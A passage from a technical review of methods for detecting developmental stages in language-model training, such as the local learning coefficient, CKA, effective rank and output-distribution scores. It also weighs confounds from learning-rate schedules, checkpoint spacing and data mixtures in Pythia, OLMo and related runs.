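The sampler's settings also need care. The estimates diverge if the step size is too large and don't settle before the chain ends if it is too small. If $\gamma$ is too small, the samples move to weights with a lower loss than the checkpoint's, and the estimated LLC can become negative, which the true LLC cannot be. Settings that work at the end of training may fail at earlier checkpoints. Batch size made almost no difference over the range tested in the published version.

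The choice of $n\beta$ is harder to justify. In theory it should be $n/\ln n$, which is about 790,000 for the 13 million examples available to the language model's sampler. The value used was 21.7, because the published version replaces $n$ with the batch size of 100. This makes sampling practical, but it lets the samples reach weights with much higher losses than the theoretical value would allow. For the regression model, the same batch-size rule would give 148, but the listed value is 66.7.

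To smooth the curves, the experiments reused the same random noise at every checkpoint. This helps when comparing checkpoints, because shared errors cancel out, but it also makes the curve look more precise than any single estimate is. In the regression run, the standard deviation between sampler seeds averaged 4.2, more than the total change of 3.56 in LR5. The falls of 12.3 in LR3 and 44.1 in LR4 are much more reliable.

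### Essential dynamics and the random-walk objection

The 2024 version had a second detector, called essential dynamics. At each checkpoint, Hoogland and colleagues recorded the model's outputs on a fixed set of inputs as one long vector. They used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few directions in which these vectors varied most during training. Plotting one component against another gives a curve, and a sharp turn in the curve might mark the end of a stage.

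But such turns also appear when there are no stages. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, analysed a walk that takes a random step in a very high-dimensional space at each moment. They proved that component $k$ accounts for a share of $6/(\pi^2k^2)$ of the variance. Over a walk of $n$ steps, its value at step $t$ follows a smooth wave:

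$$\cos\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right)$$

Since $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$, plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola. It turns exactly halfway through the walk, although the walk itself doesn't change there.

The language model's shares of variance are close to those of a random walk:

| | First component | Second component | Third component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
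| Language model | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Regression transformer | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found a similar resemblance in the weights of ResNet-50, an image classifier. The principal components of the weights over training matched those of a random walk, except that the first was larger because the weights also drifted steadily in one direction.

Hoogland and colleagues knew of this objection and treated random-walk curves as the null hypothesis. They pointed out that several components looked like waves for only part of the run. They also counted a turn only if the plots of all three pairs of components turned at the same step around one consistent point, and they called such turns "forms". This rules out the halfway turn of an ideal random walk, where not every plot turns this way.

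Taken exactly, however, the equations that define a form require all three components to stop changing at the same moment. Hoogland and colleagues report that the trajectory as a whole doesn't stop, so the forms match the equations only approximately. In one check on the language model, two numbers that should have been equal were 109 and 99. Without a similar search on simulated random walks, it is hard to say how often matches this close would occur by chance.

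The timing of the forms partly supports the stage boundaries. The language model had forms at steps 7,000 and 17,700, close to the boundaries at 6,500 and 17,000, but none near the boundaries at 900 and 8,500. The regression transformer had forms at steps 2,500, 34,500, 106,100 and 168,900. The middle two are fairly close to the boundaries at 40,000 and 126,000, but the last is in the middle of LR4. The second language form has a plausible meaning, since its most extreme outputs were often on repeated sequences, the kind that induction heads continue. Even so, the published version omits essential dynamics.

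### Single heads, susceptibilities and reinforcement learning

An LLC for the whole network can't show which part of it changed. George Wang and co-workers addressed this in 2025 with refined LLCs, which Barez and colleagues describe in their survey. One variant lets the sampler change only the weights of a single attention head. Another measures the loss on only one kind of data, such as code. In a two-layer transformer, heads with similar functions had similar LLC curves, and the method revealed a previously undocumented group of heads that memorise common token sequences.

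This is a good result for a method that isn't given the kinds of head in advance. It is less helpful for finding stage boundaries, because the heads' curves separated gradually during training. Barez and colleagues add that refined LLCs take a lot of compute to estimate and that researchers have demonstrated them only on toy models.

Susceptibilities, which Baker and colleagues proposed in 2025, use the same samples to ask how a part of the network would respond to slightly different data. Suppose the training mixture shifts a little towards code, so that the loss changes from $\ell$ to $\ell + h\,\Delta\ell$ for a small $h$. For any quantity $\phi$ tied to one head, the susceptibility is

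$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{d\langle\phi\rangle}{dh} = -\mathrm{Cov}(\phi, \Delta\ell)$$

where $\langle\phi\rangle$ is the average of $\phi$ over the samples, and the covariance is taken over them too. An analyst can therefore compute the response from existing samples, without retraining the network on the new mixture. Measuring many heads against many kinds of data gives a table of responses for each checkpoint. The table describes a stage in more detail than a single LLC can, but dividing a run into stages would still require a rule for deciding when it had changed enough.

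In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extend the LLC to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. They replace the loss with regret, the gap between the agent's expected reward and the best achievable. They prove that a generalised form of Bayesian inference trades regret against the LLC in the same way that Bayesian inference trades loss against it. Training should therefore move from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret.

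Their test used an agent looking for cheese on a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and at a random location in the rest. Wherever the cheese was, the agent at first moved up or left with equal probability. It then learned to pass through the cheese on its way to the corner if it could, and finally to go straight to the cheese. At each transition, regret dropped sharply and the estimated LLC rose, a pattern that Elliott and colleagues call "opposing staircases".

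The stages are convincing because the three policies are easy to tell apart. But the drops in regret already show these stages, and the caution about LR1 and LR2 applies here too. If the estimator subtracts the agent's regret from the average regret of the samples, a sudden drop in the agent's regret will raise the LLC unless the samples' average regret falls by as much. Reporting that average separately would show how much the LLC adds to the regret curve.

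### Could the LLC detect a stage in advance?

Barez and colleagues call the evidence for the LLC "largely retrospective", because analysts have detected transitions only after training and then matched them to known events. Nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition.

The boundary rule is partly responsible, because it needs estimates from both sides of a plateau. A slowing rise in the LLC could be the start of a boundary or a brief pause, and we can only tell which from later checkpoints. A fair test would choose the sampler's settings and the tolerance on one set of runs, then use the same values to mark boundaries in new runs before anyone examined what those models had learned.

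## Do changes in representations and outputs mark stages?

The local learning coefficient depends on how the loss responds to changes in the weights. A more direct approach is to give two checkpoints the same inputs and compare their internal activations or outputs. In Pythia models, these comparisons show large changes in the first few thousand steps, then mostly slow drift. Some apparent later transitions come from single odd checkpoints, after which the model returns to its earlier behaviour.

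### Comparing activations

Activations are the numbers that a network's layers compute while processing an input. An analyst can record a layer's activations as one vector per input at each checkpoint. The simplest comparison is the cosine similarity between two checkpoints' vectors for the same input, averaged over many inputs. This works within a single run because each neuron keeps the same position in the vector from one checkpoint to the next. But the similarity would also fall if all the vectors rotated and the next layer's weights rotated to match, which would leave the outputs unchanged.

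Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing networks, avoids this problem. Let $X$ hold the activations at one checkpoint, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and let $Y$ hold those at another. After subtracting the mean of each column,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

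where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator also equals a sum over all pairs of inputs, in which each term multiplies the pair's similarity in $X$ by its similarity in $Y$. CKA is therefore high if the inputs that resemble each other at one checkpoint also do so at the other. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes it as the cosine of the angle between two tables of pairwise similarities. It ranges from 0 to 1.

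CKA ignores rotation and uniform scaling by design. A bigger problem for finding stages is that it barely registers new features with little variance. Suppose a layer has a single feature with variance 10 and then acquires a second, unrelated one with variance 1. CKA between the two checkpoints is

$$\frac{10^2}{10\,\sqrt{10^2+1^2}} \approx 0.995$$

so an entirely new feature lowers the score by half a percent.

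Something similar may have happened in *PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), which compared language models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. CKA stayed above 0.998 in every layer, but LLaMA-3.1's pass rate on a set of maths problems rose from 43.1% to 64.6%. The comparison averaged activations over each text and used fixed texts and prompts rather than the models' own answers, so it could have missed changes that appear only while a model works through a problem.

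CKA also comes out too high when there are fewer inputs than neurons. *PRISM* used 200 inputs. With that many inputs and 4,096 neurons, two unrelated sets of random activations would score about 0.95. The bias is smaller for real activations, which vary mostly along a few directions, and some other comparisons in *PRISM* gave much lower scores. Still, a CKA close to 1 is weak evidence that nothing important has changed.

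### Blocks in a similarity matrix

Comparing every checkpoint with every other one gives a square matrix of similarities. If a run has stages, checkpoints within a stage should resemble each other more than they resemble checkpoints from other stages, so the matrix should show blocks of high similarity along its diagonal.

*Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* (2026) contains a clear example of a boundary in representations, although it compares the layers of one trained model instead of checkpoints. CKA is 0.938 between layers 4 and 5, falls to 0.162 between layers 5 and 6, and averages 0.998 across layers 6 to 12.

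Training runs are rarely this clear-cut, and a gradual change can easily look like blocks. The made-up numbers below show how similar a run's first checkpoint is to each of the next five.

| | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady drift | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Boundary after the 3rd | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The first and last checkpoints are about equally different in both runs, so comparing only those two can't reveal a boundary. The similarity between neighbouring checkpoints can. It is 0.90 throughout the drifting run, while in the other run it is 0.98 except for one drop to about 0.65. A clustering algorithm set to find two blocks would divide both runs. Uneven gaps between checkpoints can also create blocks, as the next section explains.

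Results from OLMo, a family of open language models, suggest that ordinary pretraining is closer to the drifting case. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) compared 15 checkpoints from a model's main pretraining with 15 from the second phase, when the developers trained it on more focused data. The changes in the second phase gave a clearer signal. This is a reasonable check on the method, but the developers already knew when they had changed the data.

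### Choosing checkpoints by similarity and grammar

Similarity matrices also help researchers decide which checkpoints to study. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) looked for checkpoints where both grammatical accuracy and activations changed in three models of about a billion parameters. They measured how accurately the models chose the right verb form for a subject, and the cosine similarity of middle-layer activations on the same test sentences.

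| Model | Chosen checkpoints (training tokens) | What happened to accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 128M, 1B, 4B, 286B | Rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128M and 4B |
| OLMo-1B | 2B, 4B, 33B, 3T | Mostly level after 33B |
| BLOOM-1B | 550M, 6B, 55B, 341B | Jumped at 6B and levelled off after 55B |

For Pythia, these token counts correspond to steps 64, 512, 2,000 and 143,000. The last checkpoint in each row is the end of the run, so only the others could mark a transition. In OLMo and BLOOM, the activations kept changing after accuracy had levelled off. An accuracy test alone would miss this later change, but the change seems to be a gradual refinement without an obvious boundary.

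The procedure is only partly skill-agnostic. Cosine similarity isn't specific to grammar, but Bayazit and colleagues computed it on grammar sentences and interpreted it alongside grammar accuracy. Other inputs could give different results. In *PRISM*, extra training on selected data lowered CKA in one model's final layer to about 0.63 on maths prompts but only to about 0.89 on Wikipedia text. A more skill-agnostic version would compute the matrix on a broad sample of text and choose the checkpoints before looking at any test scores.

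Bayazit and colleagues then trained a crosscoder on the chosen checkpoints to study what had changed. A crosscoder describes the activations of several checkpoints with one shared set of features, each active on only a few tokens. For each feature, they estimated how much it contributed to the correct verb form at each checkpoint. One feature that responds to plural nouns for people, such as "students", had 2% of its total effect at 1 billion training tokens, 68% at 4 billion and 30% at 286 billion. This analysis shows some of what changed across a stage boundary, but it can't date the boundary more precisely, because it uses only the checkpoints that the analyst has already chosen.

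### Do representations expand and then contract?

A single checkpoint's activations can also be summarised by how many directions they use. Take the covariance matrix of the activations over many inputs, with eigenvalues $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ in descending order, and let $p_i$ be the share of the total variance that belongs to $\sigma_i$. The effective rank, or RankMe, is

$$\mathrm{RankMe} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

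If four directions have equal variance, RankMe is 4. If their shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it is about 2.6.

A related measure, spectrum decay, fits the eigenvalues with a power law, $\sigma_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$. This α describes activations, whereas WeightWatcher's α describes weights. A larger spectrum-decay exponent means that the variance is *more* concentrated.

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, computed both measures from the final layer's activation at the last token of each text. They found three phases in OLMo-2 and in Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters:

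- **Warmup.** RankMe falls quickly while the learning rate is still rising, and the models produce repetitive text.
- **Entropy-seeking.** RankMe grows two- to threefold. The models' probabilities increasingly match those of an n-gram model that uses the longest context found in the training data.
- **Compression-seeking.** RankMe falls again. The match with n-grams stops improving, but accuracy on trivia questions rises sharply.

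RankMe's fall, rise and second fall are better evidence of stages than a simple rise would be, because a steady drift wouldn't change direction. The pattern also appears in intermediate layers and across model sizes. But a curve can turn gradually, and the three phases describe its overall shape more than they show when one phase ends and the next begins. In OLMo-2 7B, further expansions and contractions may follow late in training, so the number of phases may not always be three.

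Li and colleagues also reproduced the pattern in a small linear model, which suggests that its cause has little to do with specific skills. The model learned frequent classes first, which expanded its representations. It then had to fit the rare classes into the directions already in use, which concentrated the variance. Contraction disappeared when all classes were equally common, or when there were enough dimensions for every class. Language models meet both conditions, since some tokens are much more common than others and the vocabulary is far larger than the number of dimensions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the link with trivia accuracy is still a correlation.

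One of their experiments also casts doubt on CKA. Removing the ten directions of highest variance from Pythia-1B's activations changed its accuracy on multiple-choice science questions only from 0.84 to about 0.85. Keeping only those ten directions reduced accuracy to 0.225. CKA gives the most weight to directions of high variance, so it may mostly compare parts of the representation that the model doesn't need, at least for this test.

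### A jump between steps 256 and 512

Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, describe how activations change from layer to layer. For each document and layer, they compute two numbers:

$$u = \frac{|\delta|^2}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}\,C^2}}, \qquad d_C = \frac{(\mathrm{tr}\,C)^2}{\mathrm{tr}\,C^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference between the document's average activation and that of other documents, $C$ is the covariance of the activations within the document, and $\mathrm{tr}$ is the trace. A large $u$ means the document is easy to tell apart from others. The second number, $d_C$, is a participation ratio, which measures how many directions the document's activations vary in.

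Plotting $d_C$ against $u$ for successive layers gives a path. In eight trained models, the paths ended in the same small region, which Song and colleagues call the working phase. In most of 156 untrained networks, the paths drifted away from it. Song and colleagues then followed Pythia-1.4B through 19 checkpoints. Almost none of the deep-layer points were inside the working phase at step 256, but the vast majority were by step 512.

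A share like this can jump even when the underlying change is smooth. If all the documents move gradually across the diagram together, the share rises suddenly when they cross the edge of the region. Being inside the region also isn't a reliable sign of training, since the deep-layer points of the untrained network are already there at step 0.

A second measurement, the "inertia coefficient", provides better evidence. It describes how much of the movement between two layers carries over to the next. It was about 0.29 in the untrained networks and about zero in the trained ones. In Pythia-1.4B, it dropped to near zero in the same interval, and the drop was much larger than its variation between later checkpoints. A third quantity, the rate at which nearby paths converge, turned positive without a jump. But Song and colleagues had to pool several checkpoints to estimate it, which could make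 a sudden change look gradual.

Pythia's public checkpoints can't show how abrupt the transition was, because there are none between steps 256 and 512. A change spread evenly over those 256 steps would look the same as one that took ten steps. The result also depends on the description used, since the procedure in *The Ignition Index* found no significant changepoint at this model size.

The document dimension $d_C$ follows a longer pattern, falling sharply, recovering and then declining late in training. This resembles the phases that Li and colleagues found with RankMe. Because $d_C$ measures variation within a document and RankMe measures variation between texts, the agreement makes the sequence somewhat more convincing.

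### Comparing output distributions

Another option is to ignore activations and ask whether the model's text has changed. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, adapted a method from physics for this purpose. For each point halfway between two checkpoints, they:

1. Generate many short continuations of a prompt with each of the $L$ checkpoints before the point and the $L$ checkpoints after it.
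2. Average the probabilities that the earlier checkpoints give to each text $x$, which gives $P_{\text{left}}(x)$, and do the same for the later ones to get $P_{\text{right}}(x)$.
3. Calculate how well an ideal classifier could tell which side a text came from.

With their preferred scoring rule, the result simplifies to

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x \frac{\left(P_{\text{left}}(x)-P_{\text{right}}(x)\right)^2}{P_{\text{left}}(x)+P_{\text{right}}(x)}$$

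$D$ is 0 if the model's output distribution is the same before and after a point in training, and 1 if the model never produces the same text before and after it. If a model answers "yes" 80% of the time before the point and 40% after it, and otherwise answers "no", $D$ is about 0.17. Peaks in $D$ are candidate stage boundaries.

The method located the change correctly in a test where the answer was known. Arnold and colleagues asked a version of the Mistral language model whether various numbers were larger than 42, varying the number instead of the training step. $D$ had a clear peak around 42 and was fairly flat elsewhere.

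### What happens when checkpoints are close together

When $L = 1$ and the distributions change smoothly, the score between neighbours a distance $\delta$ apart is approximately

$$D \approx \tfrac{1}{4}\,F\,\delta^2$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information, here a measure of how quickly the output distribution changes with the training step. Doubling the spacing therefore makes the score four times as large, even if the model is changing at the same rate. Arnold and colleagues used checkpoints at equal intervals of 1,000 steps, which avoids this distortion.

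An analyst can also use the formula to check what kind of change the scores reflect, by repeating the comparison with every second checkpoint. If the model drifts steadily, small scores should become about four times as large. If it wanders randomly, they should double. If each checkpoint scatters around the same behaviour, they should stay about the same. The score for a sudden, lasting jump would also stay about the same, but it would stand out from the scores around it.

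The outputs of neighbouring Pythia checkpoints mostly show no jump late in training. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) measured the divergence between their output distributions. It was large during the early warm-up phase, then declined, and stayed in a narrow range after step 10,000 regardless of model size. This is consistent with slow drift, but distances between neighbouring checkpoints can't by themselves rule out random wandering.

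### The odd checkpoints near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000

Arnold and colleagues did find later peaks when they gave a Pythia model seven very short prompts, such as "I" and "?", and generated 1,536 ten-token continuations per prompt at each checkpoint. With $L = 1$, the average score peaked clearly near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000.

However, these peaks came from outlier checkpoints, where the output distribution changed sharply and then returned nearly to its earlier form at the next checkpoint. Arnold and colleagues confirmed this by comparing the checkpoints on either side of the outlier. A method that compares only neighbouring checkpoints would mark a transition at each peak, although the model had not entered a new stage.

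Averaging over more checkpoints reduces the problem. The table shows what $D$ would be in two extreme cases where the old and new behaviour share no texts.

| What happens | $L = 1$ | $L = 6$ |
|---|---|---|
| One odd checkpoint | Two neighbouring peaks of 1 | About 0.09 at twelve neighbouring points |
| A lasting change | One peak of 1 | A peak of 1 that falls to 0 over six points on each side |

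So an outlier becomes a low plateau while a real boundary keeps its height. With $L = 6$, Arnold and colleagues' output scores still peaked near step 80,000, for both the short prompts and 20 excerpts of web text. This peak is the best candidate for a late boundary in their results. The distribution of weights in one attention layer also changed quickly around then, but the same layer had a similar peak near step 50,000, and two other layers peaked near steps 20,000 and 40,000. It is still unknown whether the weights and the outliers are connected.

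The longer window leaves the earliest part of training without scores. With checkpoints every 1,000 steps and $L = 6$, the first possible score falls between steps 5,000 and 6,000. The method therefore can't separately date the formation of induction heads or the jump that Song and colleagues found. Its curve does begin with a large peak, but this shows only that early checkpoints differ from later ones.

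Some peaks appeared for one prompt but not another, and the short prompts were more sensitive than the web text. Arnold and colleagues see varying the prompt as a way to monitor many topics without designing a test for each. As with the token clusters, more curves mean more accidental peaks, so a candidate boundary should persist across several checkpoints and, ideally, another training seed.

### Counting words in generated text

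*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (November 2025) looks for a transition in much simpler output statistics. The paper trained a 3.6-million-parameter model, with five seeds, to write Shakespearean text one character at a time. It divided the generated text into windows of 21 words and counted how many words in each window appeared in the training text ("correct") and how many didn't.

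If correct words occurred independently at a low rate, their counts would roughly follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The paper therefore tracks the index of dispersion, which is the variance divided by the mean. This index fell from about 1 to below 1 for correct words and rose from below 1 to about 1 for incorrect words. Dispersion and the divergence from a Poisson distribution both changed sharply around steps 230 to 250, although the loss curve was smooth.

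This reversal is less informative than it seems, because every window has exactly 21 words. If each word is independently correct with probability $p$, the number of correct words has mean $21p$ and variance $21p(1-p)$, so

$$\text{dispersion of correct words} = 1-p, \qquad \text{dispersion of incorrect words} = p$$

As the model learns to spell, $p$ rises, and this alone makes the two values swap places, even if $p$ rises slowly and the words have no structure. A temporary increase in misspellings could also explain why the dispersion of correct words briefly returned towards 1 during the transition.

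The more direct evidence is that the average correct word grew from about 1.5 characters to 2.5 in the same period. At step 150 the model mostly wrote fragments, and by step 350 its most common outputs included "you", "the" and "and". The change is probably real, but the method needs a list of correct words, so it is closer to a spelling test than to a detector that works for any skill.

### Which methods date a boundary?

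A method can date a boundary between stages only if a slow drift would have produced a different result. The evidence from Pythia is uneven by that standard.

| Measurement | Result in Pythia | Does it date a boundary? |
|---|---|---|
| Activation similarity with grammar accuracy | Large changes from step 64 to step 2,000 | Only to a broad range, and for grammar |
| Effective rank | A fall, a rise and another fall | It gives an order of phases, but the turns may be gradual |
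| Working-phase share and inertia | A jump between steps 256 and 512 | Yes, to within one gap between checkpoints |
| Divergence between neighbours | A narrow range after step 10,000 | No, it describes a slow drift |
| Output score, $L = 1$ | Peaks near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000 | No, these were odd checkpoints |
| Output score, $L = 6$ | A peak near step 80,000 | Possibly, to within several thousand steps |

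The early results come from a period when the checkpoints are unevenly spaced and the learning rate is still changing. Both problems are smaller for the candidate near step 80,000, which would also be easy to test. The PolyPythias runs have checkpoints at the same steps, so an analyst could repeat the $L = 6$ comparison across ten seeds. If the peak moved or disappeared, it would probably be an accident of the original run.

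## Which boundaries come from the training recipe or the choice of checkpoints?

Some of the sharpest boundaries in a language model's training occur where the developers changed the learning rate, the data or both. Others appear only because the gaps between saved checkpoints changed. Steps 1,000 to 2,000 of the Pythia runs are especially hard to interpret, because the warm-up ends, the checkpoint spacing changes and induction heads form at nearly the same time.

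### Why the loss falls when the learning rate does

Language-model runs usually start with a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises from near zero to its peak. Two schedules are common after that. A cosine schedule lowers the rate gradually over the rest of the run. A warmup-stable-decay schedule holds it constant for most of the run, then lowers it to zero in a cooldown that typically takes up the last 20%.

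The cooldown produces a drop in loss that any changepoint method would find. In *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025) trained a 210-million-parameter model for 26,400 steps, then lowered the learning rate over another 6,600. Validation perplexity (the exponential of the loss) fell sharply during the cooldown, even though the text came from the same dataset throughout. When they repeated the cooldown from the same checkpoint with differently shaped schedules, the perplexity curve closely followed the shape of the learning-rate curve each time.

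Noise in the gradients is the usual explanation. Take the one-weight loss $L = \tfrac{1}{2}hx^2$ again, and suppose each gradient has a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The weight never settles at the minimum, and its average loss levels off at

$$\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2(2-\eta h)} \approx \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{4} \quad \text{when } \eta h \text{ is small}$$

Halving the learning rate $\eta$ therefore halves the excess loss. If $\eta h$ was 0.1 before the cut, about 87% of this drop happens within 20 steps. A network has many steep directions like this one, and flatter ones along which it progresses slowly. Researchers compare the landscape to a river valley. At a high learning rate, the weights bounce between the valley walls while drifting downstream, and at a low rate they settle towards the river. Dremov and colleagues' plots of the loss during cooldown support this picture.

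The cooldown improves the model. Dremov and colleagues note that earlier work by Hägele and others found gains on downstream tasks as well as in perplexity. But the timing of the drop depends on when the developers lowered the learning rate, and they could have produced a similar drop earlier or later by changing that schedule. The drop is therefore a poor candidate for a stage that the model reaches through learning.

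The training recipe can also create patterns in the losses of individual examples. Before the learning-rate cooldown, the model fitted the most recent training batches best. Afterwards it fitted somewhat earlier batches best, because the final updates were too small to have much effect. Clustering training examples by how their losses change could therefore group some together merely because the model had seen them at similar times.

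### The effective learning rate can change without the schedule

The schedule in the configuration file doesn't always show when the size of the updates changed in practice. If a layer's output barely depends on the overall scale of its weights, an update of a given size has less effect when the weights are large. The more relevant quantity is then the effective learning rate, which for a weight matrix $W$ is

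$$\eta_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\eta}{\|W\|}$$

where $\|W\|$ is the norm of that matrix. If the norm doubles while the scheduled rate stays constant, the effective rate halves.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, tested how much of the loss curve this ratio determines. They started with a run on a warmup-stable-decay schedule, then did three more in which the learning rate rose, fell or oscillated. In those three, they rescaled the weights at every step so that the effective rate matched the first run's. The loss curves almost coincided. Across 26 such comparisons, with models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters and three optimisers, the median gap in loss was 0.0025 nats and every gap was below 0.005. In one of the set-ups, changing the seed for the initial weights or the data order altered the loss by 0.011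 or 0.016.

The match worsened when the learning rate and norm oscillated quickly. Removing one normalisation step from the attention layers and holding the scaling factors of the others constant raised the average gap to 0.018, about as large as the seed differences. The comparison covers only the loss, so it doesn't show that the runs learned the same skills at the same times.

An analyst who checks a boundary against the learning-rate schedule should also check it against the effective rate, because weight decay can change the loss curve through the norm. When Liu and colleagues removed weight decay, the loss followed a different path, but adjusting the learning rate to restore the old effective rate brought it back to within 0.005 on average. A boundary in the weight norm also need not correspond to anything in the loss. In the run with the oscillating norm, a norm-based detector would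 find several turning points that are absent from another run with nearly the same loss curve.

### The shift between probes in PolyPythias

Changes in a model's internal representations can also follow the schedule. Van der Wal and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read seven kinds of linguistic information, such as parts of speech and sentiment, from the models' internal representations. They measured the angle between the probes for successive checkpoints, where 0° means that the information stayed in the same directions and 90° means that it moved to completely different ones. The angle increased until about step 1,000, stayed roughly level until step 10,000, and then fell to about 20° by the end of training.

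Van der Wal and colleagues observe that this roughly follows the learning-rate schedule, with a peak around step 2,000, near the end of warm-up. That is to be expected if smaller updates move the representations less. But the match isn't exact. Pythia uses a cosine schedule that ends at 10% of the peak rate, so the rate is still about 99% of its peak at step 10,000 and about three-quarters at step 50,000. The schedule is a good explanation for the later decline but not for one already under way soon after step 10,000.

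### When the data and the schedule change together

Many recent models are trained in stages by design. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three for its base models: pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, midtraining on 100 billion tokens with more mathematics, code and instructions, and a long-context stage on 50 or 100 billion tokens. It defines these stages by both the data and the learning-rate schedule. In the earlier OLMo 2 models, midtraining switches to a new data mixture while the learning rate declines linearly to zero (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025). A boundary detected there reflects a real event, but the detector can't tell which of the two changes produced it.

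The Olmo 3 recipe could also produce less obvious boundaries. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the developers planned a cosine learning-rate schedule over 5 trillion tokens, then stretched its second half to cover 5.93 trillion. From the halfway point of the original schedule, around 2.5 trillion tokens, the learning rate therefore fell about 27% more slowly than planned. A change-of-slope detector might find this bend in any measurement that closely follows the learning rate. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the developers ran midtraining twice in parallel and merged the resulting weights. In Dremov and colleagues' experiments, averaging the weights of several cooldown runs always gave better results than the separate runs. A released checkpoint can therefore improve on the one before it partly because of averaging rather than further training.

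The effects of the learning rate and the data are hard to separate in MiniLingua, a 1-billion-parameter model for 13 European languages. Over the last 10% of the run, Aksenova, Zverkov and colleagues (*MiniLingua*, 2025) lowered the learning rate linearly to zero and raised the share of high-quality text. The loss dropped sharply, which they attribute to the data. In preliminary experiments on the decay stage, the final test loss was 2.30 with 10% high-quality data and 2.16 with 30%, so the mixture did affect the loss. But all of these runs were in the decay stage, so the comparison can't show how much of the drop came from the lower learning rate. Given Dremov and colleagues' results, the learning rate probably accounted for a substantial part of it.

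Some of the drop in training loss may occur only because the new data mixture is easier to predict. Suppose the model's loss is 2.5 on web text and 2.0 on high-quality text. If the share of high-quality text rises from 10% to 30%, the average training loss falls from 2.45 to 2.35 without any change in the model. Measuring the loss on a fixed validation set avoids this problem. Separating the other two causes would take four short runs from the same checkpoint, one for each combination of old or new mixture and constant or falling learning rate.

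The data can also change without a planned switch. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) includes a second version of its model suite, trained on a deduplicated dataset of about 207 billion tokens. Each run lasts for 300 billion tokens, so these models start repeating their data around step 99,000. A drop in training loss at that point could occur because the model had already trained on the text. The standard models don't start a second pass there, so they can serve as a comparison.

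### Does changing the data order change the states?

If HMM states reflected what a model was learning, one might expect them to change with the order of the training data. Elgaar and Amiri tested this by training Pythia models on the same text in four orders. One was random, and the others sorted the text by the age at which people learn its words, by word frequency, or by the variety of its verbs. They kept the learning rate, batch size and optimiser the same, then fitted one five-state HMM jointly to weight statistics from the 14-million-parameter runs.

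Models went through the same sequence of phases under all four data orders, but the time they spent in each phase differed. Models trained in order of word frequency spent longer in the second phase, while those trained in the other two sorted orders spent longer in the third. Elgaar and Amiri conclude that data order changes how quickly a model moves through the phases but does not create new ones.

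Every run had the same schedule, so the differences in duration show that the schedule doesn't fully determine when the states change. The shared sequence is much weaker evidence for shared stages, because fitting one HMM to all the runs makes a shared sequence likely. Suppose one weight statistic rises from 0 to 1 in every run, in a straight line under one data order and as the square root of time under another. An HMM whose five states divide that range equally would put both runs through the same states in the same order. The first run would spend 20% of its time in each state, and the second would spend 4%, 12%, 20%, 28% and 36%. The runs would share a sequence but differ in durations, as reported, even though neither has any stages.

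Elgaar and Amiri standardise the trajectory of each statistic before fitting the HMM, which makes agreement even more likely. If they do this separately for each run, a norm that rises in a straight line from 100 to 150 becomes identical to one that rises from 100 to 300. The HMM could then no longer assign the second run a separate state based on its larger norm.

Joint fitting doesn't guarantee a shared sequence, however. With five states available, the HMM could have used one only for an order whose statistics moved in an unusual direction, and it didn't. But it may be too coarse to detect real differences between orders. In models of up to 160 million parameters, the singular values of the output layer suddenly became much more uneven late in training under random ordering, but not under the sorted orders. The joint HMM still gave all four orders the same sequence, possibly because its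 statistics average over all the weight matrices, which would dilute a change in a single layer.

A better test would fit the HMM to three of the orders and check how well it described the fourth, compared with an HMM fitted to the fourth alone. Elgaar and Amiri also trained a 31-million-parameter model with the verb-variety order reversed, but they compared its accuracy and output layer, not its states. If an HMM applied to that run gave the same sequence of states, the states would probably reflect the optimiser and the schedule more than the content of the text.

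Sorting also changes which sources a model sees at each point in training. The frequency order, for example, puts much of the code early and much of the general web text late. All three scores correlate with how hard a text is to predict (correlations of 0.62 to 0.76), so the training loss of a sorted run partly tracks the difficulty of the current text. As with MiniLingua, an analyst would need a fixed validation set to see what the model had learned.

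### What happens between steps 1,000 and 2,000 in Pythia?

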